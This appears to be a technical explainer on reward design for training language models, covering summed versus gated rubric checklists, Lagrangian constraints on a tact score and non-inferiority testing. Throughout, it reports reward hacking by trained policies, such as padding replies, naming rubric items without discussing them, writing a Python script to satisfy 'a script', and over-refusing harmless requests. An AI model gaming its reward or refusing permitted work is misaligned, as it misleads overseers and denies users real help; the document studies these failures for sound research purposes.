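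If ten equal items are split into two groups of five, each group adds 0.5 to the reward only when all five of its items are met. In a plain sum, meeting an item adds 0.1. With groups, it adds an average of 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.33, if the policy meets each of the other four items 90% of the time, but only about 0.004 if it meets each of them 30% of the time. The policy therefore gains most by completing groups that are nearly complete. In a group it usually fails, it gains almost nothing by meeting one more item, so it learns very little from either easy or difficult items there.

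Grouping also doesn't give the decisive item any special status. Suppose the reply that tells the woman she has cancer meets every item in the first group and none in the second, while the reply that doesn't tell her fails only two items, both in the first group. Each completes one group, so both score 0.5.

With ProRubric, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage, beating the summed checklist on both. Its reply about the baby's fever was about half as long and met both criteria. But its appropriateness score was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers point out that the reward is still a sum across groups, so extra material still raises it. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The researchers also note that the untrained model scores well on appropriateness partly because it gives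 cautious answers that leave out a good deal. When the two judges compared the models without a checklist, they disagreed about which was better: DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in only 33.1% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 80.2%.

Grouping also slowed the loss of appropriateness. In a repeat of the training runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps under the summed reward, while ProRubric's policy was still at 50.3. By step 300, the summed-reward policy was at 23.8 and ProRubric's was at 35.3. Grouping made the loss smaller but did not prevent it, so a developer who uses it still has to decide when to stop training.

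### Is the addition really to blame?

Before any training, the researchers looked for the problem by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100. The middle column gives the results when the judge saw the original items, word for word, in ProRubric's groups.

| Edit | Summed items | Same items, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
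| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When checklist items are summed, adding a name to the answer raises the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowers it by less than a harmless paraphrase raises it. Even ProRubric subtracts only 2.2 points for that deletion. That drop is probably so small because many of the answers had already failed the relevant group before the deletion, and a group's failure is penalized only once.

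The test takes little effort, and a developer could adapt it to tact. The developer would add a stock sentence of sympathy to a few hundred replies, separately delete the sentence that answers the patient's question from the same replies, and compare how much each edit changes the reward. If adding the sympathy raises the reward more than deleting the answer lowers it, training will probably produce a policy that expresses sympathy and evades the question.

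The researchers then trained policies with one thing changed at a time:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Summed items | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Summed, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Summed, critical items weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Summed, strong KL penalty (β = 0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
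| Same items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same items, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness, since answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. The strong KL penalty protected appropriateness, but mostly by keeping the policy close to where it started. Weaker penalties helped ProRubric but not the summed reward. With β = 0.01, ProRubric kept appropriateness at 48.0 and still raised coverage to 30.5, which looks like the best compromise in the paper.

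Changing the judge altered the scores but not the main result. GPT-5.6-luna gave the untrained model 33.7 for appropriateness, the summed policy 14.4 and ProRubric 20.3. The training data don't seem to be the cause either, because a model that imitated sample answers from the same collection reached 66.3, above the untrained model.

This is good evidence against scoring items separately and adding them up, but much weaker evidence for gates. Two methods without an all-or-nothing condition did as well as ProRubric: a judge that reads the whole list and gives one overall mark, and a version of ProRubric with partial credit. The researchers say they haven't shown that strict conjunction is the better rule. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that an overall grade worked better than explicit summing.

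Adding one heavily weighted item to the summed checklist raised appropriateness nearly as much as regrouping did, from 26.0 to 34.2. The item tested whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. Adding it to ProRubric gave 43.1. The researchers don't count the item as part of their method because it covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. That overlap is little reason for a developer to avoid the item, provided the judge can grade it. Here the judge often couldn't, since a stronger judge reviewed a sample of the item's failing verdicts on the untrained model's answers and found 52% of them unwarranted.

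The damage also depends on the task. On a separate set of four general criteria, training on summed items lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The medical checklists were the easiest to satisfy by merely mentioning things. ProRubric did better than summing in all four domains, but slightly worse on a test of research questions that call for exhaustive answers.

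### Why a larger weight may not be enough

A sum can prevent other items from making up for a failure on the decisive item if that item is heavy enough. If the other nine items each have a weight of 1, a decisive item with a weight above 9 ensures that a reply which meets it beats one that doesn't. The reweighting experiment only tripled the weights of critical items, which made up 13.5% of the lists. If all items had started with equal weights, the critical ones would still have weighed less than the rest combined.

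An item's stated weight may also differ from its actual influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give each item a continuous score. They define an item's reward gain as

average score of responses that meet the item − average score of responses that don't.

The item's influence on the reward is its weight multiplied by this gain. Suppose a judge that marks from 0 to 100 gives an average of 95 to replies that plainly say "cancer" and 5 to replies that don't. The same judge is less sure about condescension, and gives an average of 60 to replies that avoid it and 40 to replies that don't. The gains are 90 and 20, so with equal weights the first item counts 4.5 times as much as the second. Yes/no verdicts have the same problem, because the gain is then how much more often the judge passes replies that meet the item than replies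 that don't.

Rescaling the scores so that every item has the same gain can make the rankings worse. Fan and colleagues tried this using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of response sets in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Rescaling gives a poorly judged item more influence, but it also enlarges the judge's errors on that item. In the example, the judge's random errors about condescension would become 4.5 times larger relative to its errors about the word "cancer".

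Fan and colleagues had more success with clipping. For each prompt, their method divides all the item scores into a low cluster and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. This raised the rates of exact rankings to 77.2% and 16.1%. Mistral-7B scored 52.2 on WritingBench after training with the clipped scores, compared with 45.8 after training with unclipped scores and 43.3 before training.

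Clipping stops one extreme score from outweighing several moderate ones, but it can't stop several lesser items from outweighing a decisive one. In these ranking tests, the correct order depends only on how many items each response meets, so a reply that omits the word "cancer" but meets eight other items should rank above one that includes it but meets fewer items in total. It is therefore unsurprising that using the dataset's own importance weights produced fewer exactly correct rankings in four of ten comparisons.

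### Other ways to impose a condition

Developers used gates on the reward before they used long checklists. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced CGPO, a method from Meta in which a reward model scores the general quality of an answer and separate judges check conditions. The conditions cover known weaknesses of the reward model. For example, it sometimes gives high scores to wrong maths solutions and to refusals of harmless questions, so the judges check that maths answers are correct and that harmless questions aren't refused. In the version closest to ordinary reinforcement learning, an answer that breaks any condition gets a reward of 0. Performance on coding tests kept improving with CGPO, whereas with a standard method it dropped sharply after a certain amount of training.

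*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) applies the idea to checklists for questions about images. It marks each item as essential or additional. If a response fails any essential item, or only partly satisfies two or more of them, its whole reward is 0. Otherwise, its reward is the weighted sum of its scores on all items. This is the rule that turns 0.5 and 0.8 into 0.5 and 0. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, policies trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than policies rewarded only for the final answer. But the method has several other new parts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this rule.

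A gate can also target a trick that the policy has already found. In *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a judge compares the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a reference answer from a stronger model. If the response seems to have earned credit through a loophole, the judge rewrites the item or adds a new one that forbids the trick. A response that breaks an added item gets a reward of 0. In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script and the policy wrote a Python script, which satisfied an item that required only "a script". The new item required a broadcast or announcement script.

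Li and colleagues tested this veto against a version that averaged the new items with the rest. The veto did better on all three benchmarks, including InfoBench, where it scored 82.9 against 80.8. But its value depends on catching real tricks, because a mistaken veto gives a good answer the full penalty. When the judge had a reference answer, stronger judges agreed with 95.2% of its decisions about loopholes. Without one, they agreed with only 65.3%, and the InfoBench score was 77.4, lower than the 81.2 from an ordinary fixed checklist.

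*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen et al., 2026) makes the condition narrower and softer. Its method, GEAR, links related checklist items in two ways. A prerequisite link makes credit for one item depend on another, as when credit for using evidence well depends on having the facts right. An activation link makes an item apply only in certain circumstances. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical caution applies only if the response gives medical advice.

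Let p be the judge's score for the dependent item, from 0 to 1, and q the estimated probability that the response meets the condition. The adjusted score is

p × (q + (1 − q) × λ),

where λ is the share of the credit that survives if the response doesn't meet the condition. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation link. An item with several conditions gets one such factor for each.

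Suppose a reply scores 0.9 for explaining the woman's treatment options, and a strong prerequisite for this credit is that the reply says she has cancer. If the judge estimates a 0.45 probability that the prerequisite is met, the adjusted score is 0.50. At 0.55, it is 0.58. A hard gate with a threshold of 0.5 would give 0 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, although the judge's estimate has hardly changed.

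Lv and colleagues compared the three rules with two policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives average scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Policy | Weighted sum | Hard gates | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than the plain sum. In human-labelled cases, hard gates kept 23% of the credit that responses deserved, compared with 65% for GEAR. Randomly rewiring the links lowered the medical score slightly below that of the sum, so the links also have to make sense. In blind comparisons, people preferred GEAR to the sum in 72.9% of pairs that weren't ties.

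This seems to conflict with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where strict grouping did better than the sum, but the two designs differ. GEAR's hard gates acted on separate item scores from a fairly small judge, so each uncertain score could cancel others. In the grouping experiment, the judge read all the items in a group together and gave one verdict, so it may have overlooked a trivial failure. If so, the rule that "all items must hold" worked more like an overall judgement than a strict gate.

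### What a gate costs

The policy learns nothing from a gate when every response fails it. If the policy meets the condition 10% of the time and writes eight responses to a prompt, all eight will fail about 43% of the time. They then all get a reward of 0, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. Xu and colleagues' other two versions of CGPO can skip such prompts, and one of them first tries to use a stored reference answer that passes. Putting a whole checklist into a single ProRubric group had a similar effect. About two thirds of the sets of responses received identical rewards, some perhaps because every response passed, and coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups.

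A very heavy weight avoids this problem. If the decisive item in the ten-item checklist weighs 10 and the others 1 each, the reply that tells the woman she has cancer scores 14 ÷ 19 = 0.74 and the one that doesn't scores 8 ÷ 19 = 0.42. The order is right, and replies that all fail the decisive item still get different scores. But when no reply tells her, the policy will learn to write fuller and warmer replies that don't tell her either.

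The judge's mistakes also do more harm when items are gates. With ten equally weighted items that add to the reward, one wrong verdict changes a reply's score by 0.1, but a wrong verdict on a gate can remove the whole reward. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained was right on 95.0% of items, but with about three items per response, it was right on every item for only 87.3% of responses. If a judge is right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets eight verdicts all right only 66% of the time. Each added gate is therefore another chance to reject a good answer.

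GRPO magnifies both kinds of error. Suppose four replies all deserve 0.8, but the judge wrongly fails one of them on the gate. That reply gets an advantage of −1.7 and the others get +0.6, so training discourages a reply that was as good as the rest. Now suppose all four replies should fail, but the judge passes one and gives it 0.8. That reply gets +1.7 and the others get −0.6, so training makes whatever misled the judge more common.

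A gate therefore suits an item that a judge can check reliably and whose failure nothing else in the reply can make up for. "Does the reply say plainly that this is cancer?" comes close, but both of the replies compared earlier pass it, so it wouldn't help to choose between them. A gate on leaving out survival figures she hasn't asked for would reduce the longer reply's score from 0.75 to 0 and leave the shorter one's at 0.775. A judge can check that by reading the reply and her message. "Does the reply suit what she can take in right now?" best captures the difference between the two replies, but it would make a poor gate because each wrong guess by the judge could reduce a good reply's score to 0.

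## How can a quality be held at a level instead of increased?

A judge that is too error-prone to accept or reject single replies may still give a useful average. If its errors about tact are random, most of them cancel out over a few hundred replies. A developer can then hold the policy's average tact score at a set level instead of rewarding ever higher scores.

Suppose a judge scores each of the health assistant's replies from 0 to 1 for tact. Its average follows real tact reasonably well up to about 0.80. Beyond that, the policy gains points mainly by repeating phrases such as "I'm so sorry". The developer sets a floor of 0.70, so training maximises

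R subject to T ≥ 0.70,

where R is again the average reward for everything else and T is the average tact score.

### A weight that adjusts itself

The usual way to solve such a problem is to give the tact score a weight that changes during training, called a Lagrange multiplier (λ). The policy maximises

R + λ × (T − 0.70),

and after each batch of replies the training program sets

new λ = old λ + step size × (0.70 − T),

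or 0 if the result would be negative. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives this rule for use with GRPO. With a step size of 0.5 and λ starting at 0, four updates might go like this:

| Measured T | Shortfall (0.70 − T) | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.66 | 0.04 | +0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0.72 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
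| 0.75 | −0.05 | −0.025 | 0.035 |

The developer chooses the floor for tact, and training adjusts the weight λ, raising it while the policy is below the floor and lowering it while the policy is above. If T stayed at 0.75, λ would reach 0 after two more updates, and training would stop rewarding tact until T dropped below 0.70 again. If training converges, either λ is 0 and T is at least 0.70, or λ is at a weight that holds T at exactly 0.70.

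While λ is above 0, a more tactful reply still gets a higher reward than a less tactful one. The constraint holds only the average at a level, because λ shrinks whenever average tact is above the floor. The method also requires a floor that some policy can at least slightly exceed. If no policy can reach 0.70, λ keeps growing until the model sacrifices accuracy for tact.

GRPO's rescaling within each group can cancel the multiplier. If four replies are equally accurate and differ only in tact, multipliers of 0.035 and 3 produce the same advantages. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, ran into this problem when training a model with 2 billion parameters to decline harmful requests about images. The multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the model did not become safer. The model assisted with 10.2% of harmful requests, compared with 8.9% after training without a constraint.

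The remedy is to calculate a separate advantage for each quality, then multiply the tact advantage by λ and add it to the other. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested a constrained version of GRPO on school mathematics. Length was the main reward, and the constraints were correctness, format and giving a whole number as the answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, correctness reached 88.7%, compared with 76.8% for an earlier method that also combined separate advantages. A program can check all three constraints exactly, so this is good evidence that the multiplier works, but little evidence that it would work for a quality whose score is only roughly right.

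### Floors, ceilings and fixed targets

The proxy point, here 0.80, is the score beyond which further increases go with worse real quality. A floor prevents over-optimisation only if nothing in the reward besides the tact term pushes the score up. If the accuracy reward and the judge of tact both give long replies higher scores, T will keep rising above the floor of 0.70 even with λ at 0, and it can pass 0.80.

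With a ceiling, training maximises a reward that may include tact, subject to the tact score T ≤ 0.80. Once T passes 0.80, the multiplier λ subtracts tact points from the reward. This stops upward drift but doesn't stop tact from falling. A fixed target, such as T = 0.75, corrects drift in both directions because λ can be negative as well as positive.

Ceilings and targets have a drawback that floors don't. The developer can't tell from the judge's score whether a rise from 0.80 to 0.85 came from padding or from real tact, so a ceiling penalises both. The policy may even return to 0.80 by dropping the tact and keeping the padding.

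### The GPT-2 experiment

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) were the first to study over-optimisation with combined rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small model even for 2023, to write the next line of everyday conversations. The reward combined two scores: METEOR, which measures how closely the model's wording matches the line a person wrote, and an intent score, which checks whether the two lines do the same kind of thing, such as asking a question or giving information.

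To find the proxy points, they first trained policies on one score at a time with no KL penalty and tracked a separate measure of quality. For both scores, quality rose and then fell as the score increased. They then fitted a surface to the data from all these runs to estimate quality from the two scores together. Estimated quality was highest at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These values differed from the peaks they had found separately because the scores are correlated, so raising one also changes the other.

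They used these values as limits in three ways and compared the results with ordinary training. All runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO). This older method, which is related to GRPO, trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards.

| Method | What training maximises | Limits on the two scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | Weighted sum of the scores, with a KL penalty | None | Lower quality than the floor or the fixed target |
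| Floor | Closeness to the starting model | At or above the proxy points | Among the best, but intent drifted past its proxy point |
| Ceiling | Weighted sum of the scores | At or below the proxy points | Stayed within the limits, but training was unstable |
| Fixed target | Closeness to the starting model | At the proxy points | Slightly the best by the end |

Moskovitz and colleagues think the floor's drift on intent, the weakness described above, may explain why the fixed target finished slightly ahead. The fixed target was also more stable than ordinary PPO when they trained both for three times as long. When they set the targets 10% lower, quality improved faster at first but levelled off too soon. When they set them 10% higher, the policy went past the useful range and quality was worse. Targets from the joint surface worked better than targets from the two separate peaks.

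"Quality" in these conversations was an average of six automatic measures of wording and variety, with no human ratings. The researchers chose the measures because over-optimising either score could lower them, not to model what people like. The experiment therefore supports the method more than it supports any particular threshold.

### When the score stays put but the quality moves

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tried the same idea on learned rewards for a chat model. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxies, with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on each proxy and compared methods including constrained PPO.

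The constraint held the proxy score near its threshold, but the larger model's score kept changing. Training was also unstable, which the researchers attribute to the multiplier.

Many different policies can have an average tact score of 0.70, which is a serious problem for the whole approach. One policy reaches that score by leaving out frightening statistics, and another by including them with an apology. If replies that apologise are easier to combine with a high accuracy score, training can shift the policy from omitting the statistics to apologising for them without breaching the constraint. A threshold that separated good policies from bad ones in the trial runs may therefore not do so in the next run.

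Dai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. The proxy agreed with the larger model on 75.9% of comparisons when the replies contained only words plausible in that data, and on 58.1% when they contained implausible ones. Their method gives implausible words the lowest possible value and leaves the rest of the scoring unchanged. It received the highest scores from the larger model at all three proxy sizes. They were comparing their own method with rivals, and no people judged the replies in the main experiments, but their explanation fits earlier findings about reward models.

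A constant error in the judge causes a simpler problem. If the judge overrates tact by 0.08 on average, a policy held at a score of 0.70 has an actual tact of 0.62. Han works out two cases in which the error is large. If the judge overrates tact so much that the starting policy already passes, λ stays at 0 and the constraint has no effect. If it underrates tact so much that no policy can pass, λ rises to the maximum the developer has set. Either error can occur even when the judge ranks replies perfectly.

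In Han's experiment, the limits were 10% for helping with harmful requests and 10% for refusing harmless ones. The scorer reported that the model refused 18% of harmless requests when the true rate was about 2%. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising, which pushed the model to refuse less and worked against the limit on harm. Han corrected the scores used for the constraint with a conversion curve fitted to labelled replies. The table gives averages over three runs:

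| Training | Helped with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Constraint, raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Constraint, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

About 200 labels for each question reduced the error to around 0.01. The labels came from a stronger language model, which also graded the results, but a curve fitted to another judge's labels worked nearly as well. For tact, the labels would have to come from people whose judgement the developer trusts. The labels should also cover replies from several stages of training, because one of the scorer's two errors changed as the policy changed.

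### From Safe RLHF to a multiplier at inference

Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), brought constraints into mainstream work on chat models. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises average helpfulness while using a multiplier to keep average harm at or below a limit. Later methods change how training finds the policy and the multiplier. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trains directly on preferences. Its multiplier rose while the model exceeded the harm limit and fell once harm was within the limit, as in the worked example.

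The adjustment doesn't always settle. In the worked example, λ was still 0.035 when T had reached 0.75, so training kept pushing tact up after the policy had met the floor. The policy may have overshot by the time λ reaches 0, and T may then fall well below 0.70 before λ recovers. T could average exactly 0.70 over the whole run while swinging between 0.60 and 0.80. But the developer releases the model from the end of the run, and can't simply average the weights of all the earlier versions.

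Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show this with a simple game in which one player chooses x to maximise x × y and the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players adjust at the same time with a step size of 0.1, each update moves them about 0.5% further from the solution, so after 500 updates they are about 12 times as far away as at the start. An "optimistic" update, in which each player first predicts the next adjustment and then corrects for it, fixes this. They prove that with this update the final policy converges to the best one if training can set the probability of every reply freely. For a real network, they prove that the final policy ends up near the best one, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

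Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, treat the multiplier as an opponent too, and prove that constrained training is a special case of training against the worst plausible objective. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed-weight penalty on the amount by which average harm exceeds the limit. For tact, the penalty would be proportional to 0.70 − T when T is below 0.70 and zero otherwise. This is simpler, but the developer again has to choose a weight, and if it is too small, average tact will stay below the floor.

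A developer can also leave the model unchanged and apply the multiplier when it answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, have the model write several replies and pick the one with the highest value of

helpfulness − λ × harm.

Average harm never increases as λ rises, so a quick search on a small set of prompts finds the right λ. The same method for tact would choose the reply with the highest accuracy + λ × tact. Suppose one draft scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for tact, and another scores 0.8 for both. The method would choose the first draft when λ is below one third and the second when λ is above it.

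With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the search gave λ = 0.6. Smaller values let harm exceed the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Safe RLHF achieved the best balance, but it requires retraining. This method lets a developer change the limit in minutes, though the model must write several replies to every question.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the chosen replies hardly changed with λ. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were closely correlated (0.73), unlike those of the specialised scorers (0.13), so Chittepu and colleagues conclude that it merged the two into one impression of quality. The changes may also have been too small to matter to a reader. If a judge merged accuracy and tact in this way, any constraint on tact would also partly constrain accuracy.

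### Paying less for each extra point

A gentler option is to keep tact in the reward but make each further point worth less. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace a score with

log σ(score − reference level), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

On a reward model's open-ended scale, a one-point gain is then worth 0.81 to a reply that starts two points below the reference level, but only 0.08 to one that starts two points above it. A slight improvement in something already good can't make up for a very tactless passage.

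*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) bases its version on the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe goods that are very valuable when scarce and worth little when plentiful. The transformed reward rises steeply in a straight line up to a threshold, then more and more slowly. In the setting that worked best, the threshold was 0, each point below it lowered the reward by 2, and a score of r above it gave a reward of log(r + 1). Raising a score from −1 to 0 therefore added 2 to the reward, while raising it from 2 to 3 added only 0.29.

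They applied this to the harmlessness score of a 2-billion-parameter model and left helpfulness alone. A language model then compared the answers with those of a policy trained on the plain sum. The table gives the share of comparisons the new policy won, counting a tie as half a win:

| Transformation of the harmlessness score | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper below the threshold, flatter above | 61% | 52% |
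| Flatter above only | 57% | 27% |
| Steeper below only | 57% | 59% |

Flattening alone, which stops rewarding further increases, did badly, and the policy often avoided answering the question. The steeper penalty alone did about as well as the full transformation, so this experiment is better evidence for punishing low scores than for ignoring high ones. The results also depended heavily on the settings. When the researchers transformed helpfulness instead, moving the threshold from −3 to 0 in one setting cut the helpfulness win rate, excluding ties, from 59% to 29%.

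Evidence for limiting high scores comes from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and found that a fixed ceiling on the reward of each response reduced reward hacking. They then compared several transformations, using the rate at which the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model, corrected for length:

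| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to a band around its running average | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference answer's score | 70.8% |

The clipped score probably failed because the band rose with the policy's scores. The log-sigmoid flattens at the top but has no lower limit, whereas the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should have limits, rise quickly at first and then level off.

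The benefit was smaller with GRPO. They suggest this is because limits mainly help to stabilise the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's rescaling may be another reason, since it enlarges the tiny differences that remain between replies well above the reference level. A hard cap avoids this because all replies above it get exactly the same score.

These transformations reduce the reward for raising tact, but none of them holds it at a level. The score can still drift upwards for other reasons, and accuracy can still outweigh the penalty for low tact. However, the transformations are easier to add than a multiplier and don't oscillate.

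### Choosing the level

The easiest threshold to set is the reference policy's average score. The developer only needs to score a sample of that policy's replies, and can have people check the judge on the same sample. This threshold keeps tact from getting worse but doesn't require it to improve, even if the model's current level is low.

Whether to set a higher threshold is partly a value judgment. In the study of constrained training on preferences, loosening the harm limit made the model more helpful but less harmless, and the researchers picked the limit that seemed to balance the two well. Developers can't determine by measurement how much accuracy a slightly kinder answer is worth. They can use ratings to locate the proxy point, which is the highest level worth considering, but only if they trust those ratings more than the judge.

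Moskovitz and colleagues used ten training runs to find their proxy points, each taking 8 to 10 hours on one processor. They also tried a search that used less computation, within a single run of about 20 hours. The program trained the policy toward a pair of targets, measured quality, and used the result to choose the next pair. This worked well, but the range of achievable targets was small, so the search may have started close to a good answer. One run of this search stopped at a pair that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

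Their quality measure was automatic and practically free. With human ratings, the search would take far more work. Rating 100 replies at each of ten points in ten runs, with three raters per reply, would require 30,000 ratings, or 1,000 hours at two minutes each. A search within one run that stops for ratings 12 times would require 3,600 ratings, or 120 hours. Even then, the peak would be hard to locate precisely. If tact ratings typically vary by 0.2 from reply to reply, the averages of two equally tactful versions of the policy will often differ by 0.03 by chance.

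For most developers, it probably makes more sense to start at the reference policy's average, raise the floor in small steps, and have people rate a sample after each step. If the score rises but the human ratings don't, the developer can return to the previous floor. The ratings need to continue after that, because Dai and colleagues' result means a steady score of 0.70 doesn't guarantee steady tact.

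## How can a constraint work when the quality has no reliable score?

A developer can't enforce a floor on average tact without measuring tact, so a floor doesn't avoid the problem of a poor tact score. The developer has to use the same judge that was too unreliable to supply a reward to check whether the policy's average is above 0.70. While the Lagrange multiplier is above zero, that judge's scores are also part of the reward.

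A constraint that needs a score for every reply can't work without a reliable score, but a developer has other options that require much less. It may be enough to check that tact hasn't got worse, to keep the whole policy near its starting point, to remove the incentive to change tact, or to keep tact out of training and monitor it.

### Checking only for a decline

People often find it easier to say which of two replies is more tactful than to score either one, and the human ratings that Furuhashi and colleagues used fit this pattern. Judges can still miss small differences, as Chen and colleagues found with language-model judges.

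To use comparisons, the developer has the trained policy and the reference policy answer the same prompts. Graders see each pair of replies in random order, without knowing which policy wrote which, and pick the more tactful one. If tact hasn't changed, graders should pick the trained policy's reply about half the time.

A result near 50% proves little by itself, because a small study can easily miss a real difference, as *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out. Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test to show that a new treatment isn't materially worse than an old one. The test assumes that the new treatment is worse by at least a set margin unless the data rule that out. With a margin of 5 points, the developer assumes that the trained policy's true share is 45% or less until the graders' choices show otherwise.

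The usual way to choose the sample size, which *Superiority and non-inferiority* describes, is to make sure that an equally good version will probably pass. Suppose the developer accepts a 5% risk of passing a policy whose true share is 45%, and wants an 80% chance of passing one whose true share is 50%. The number of pairs is then

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 620.

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to 5% and 80%, 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a single choice, and 0.05 is the margin. The trained policy passes if graders prefer it in at least 300 of the 620 pairs, or 48.4%. The margin of error is 3.3 points, so 300 wins are just enough to rule out a true share of 45%. At three minutes a pair, the test takes 31 hours of grading. With a margin of 10 points instead of 5, it would need only 155 pairs, and with a margin of 2.5 points, about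 2,470.

No formula gives the margin. *Superiority and non-inferiority* recommends the smallest difference that matters in practice, which researchers can find by asking clinicians and patients. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 points among 58 trials that compared percentages, so 5 points is fairly strict. Guidelines summarised in *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* require researchers to fix the margin in advance. Otherwise a developer could choose a margin to fit the result.

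Researchers already use such tests for qualities that people judge by eye. *Deep-learning based image reconstruction enables reduced dose CT pulmonary angiography* tested whether chest scans with less radiation were still good enough. The researchers measured image noise and also used subjective quality ratings. They expected the original scans to get an average rating of 4.0 and allowed a drop of 0.2.

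### What noisy graders do to the test

Suppose a grader picks the wrong reply with probability e, whichever policy wrote it. Then

observed share = e + (1 − 2e) × true share,

where the true share is the percentage of pairs in which the trained policy's reply really is more tactful. Errors pull the observed share towards 50%, so the gap that the test has to detect shrinks:

| Wrong choices | A true share of 45% appears as | Pairs needed |
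|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 620 |
| 10% | 46% | 970 |
| 20% | 47% | 1,720 |
| 30% | 48% | 3,860 |
| 40% | 49% | 15,460 |

Noise in the grades makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass because it hides harm. Researchers trying to show an improvement have a reason to reduce noise, but a developer who only needs to pass a non-inferiority test lacks that incentive. If the graders are wrong 30% of the time and the developer still uses 45% as the limit, the test accepts a true share as low as 37.5%. If the graders choose at random, the observed share will be about 50% however tactless the policy has become, and the policy will pass the 620-pair test about 80% of the time.

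The US Food and Drug Administration, quoted by the regulatory society RAPS, warns that this kind of test rests on an assumption that its own data can't confirm, which is that it would have detected a difference if there were one. *Dose reduction and withdrawal strategy for TNF-inhibitors in psoriatic arthritis* describes one way to show this, which is to add a third group that receives a clearly worse treatment. The researchers in that trial didn't add one, partly because they had validated outcome measures. Developers have no validated measure of tact, so they should include an equivalent, such as 100 pairs in which one reply is a deliberately blunter version of the other. If the graders don't clearly prefer the originals, a pass on the real pairs isn't evidence that tact was preserved. Even if they do, they will err more often on subtler differences.

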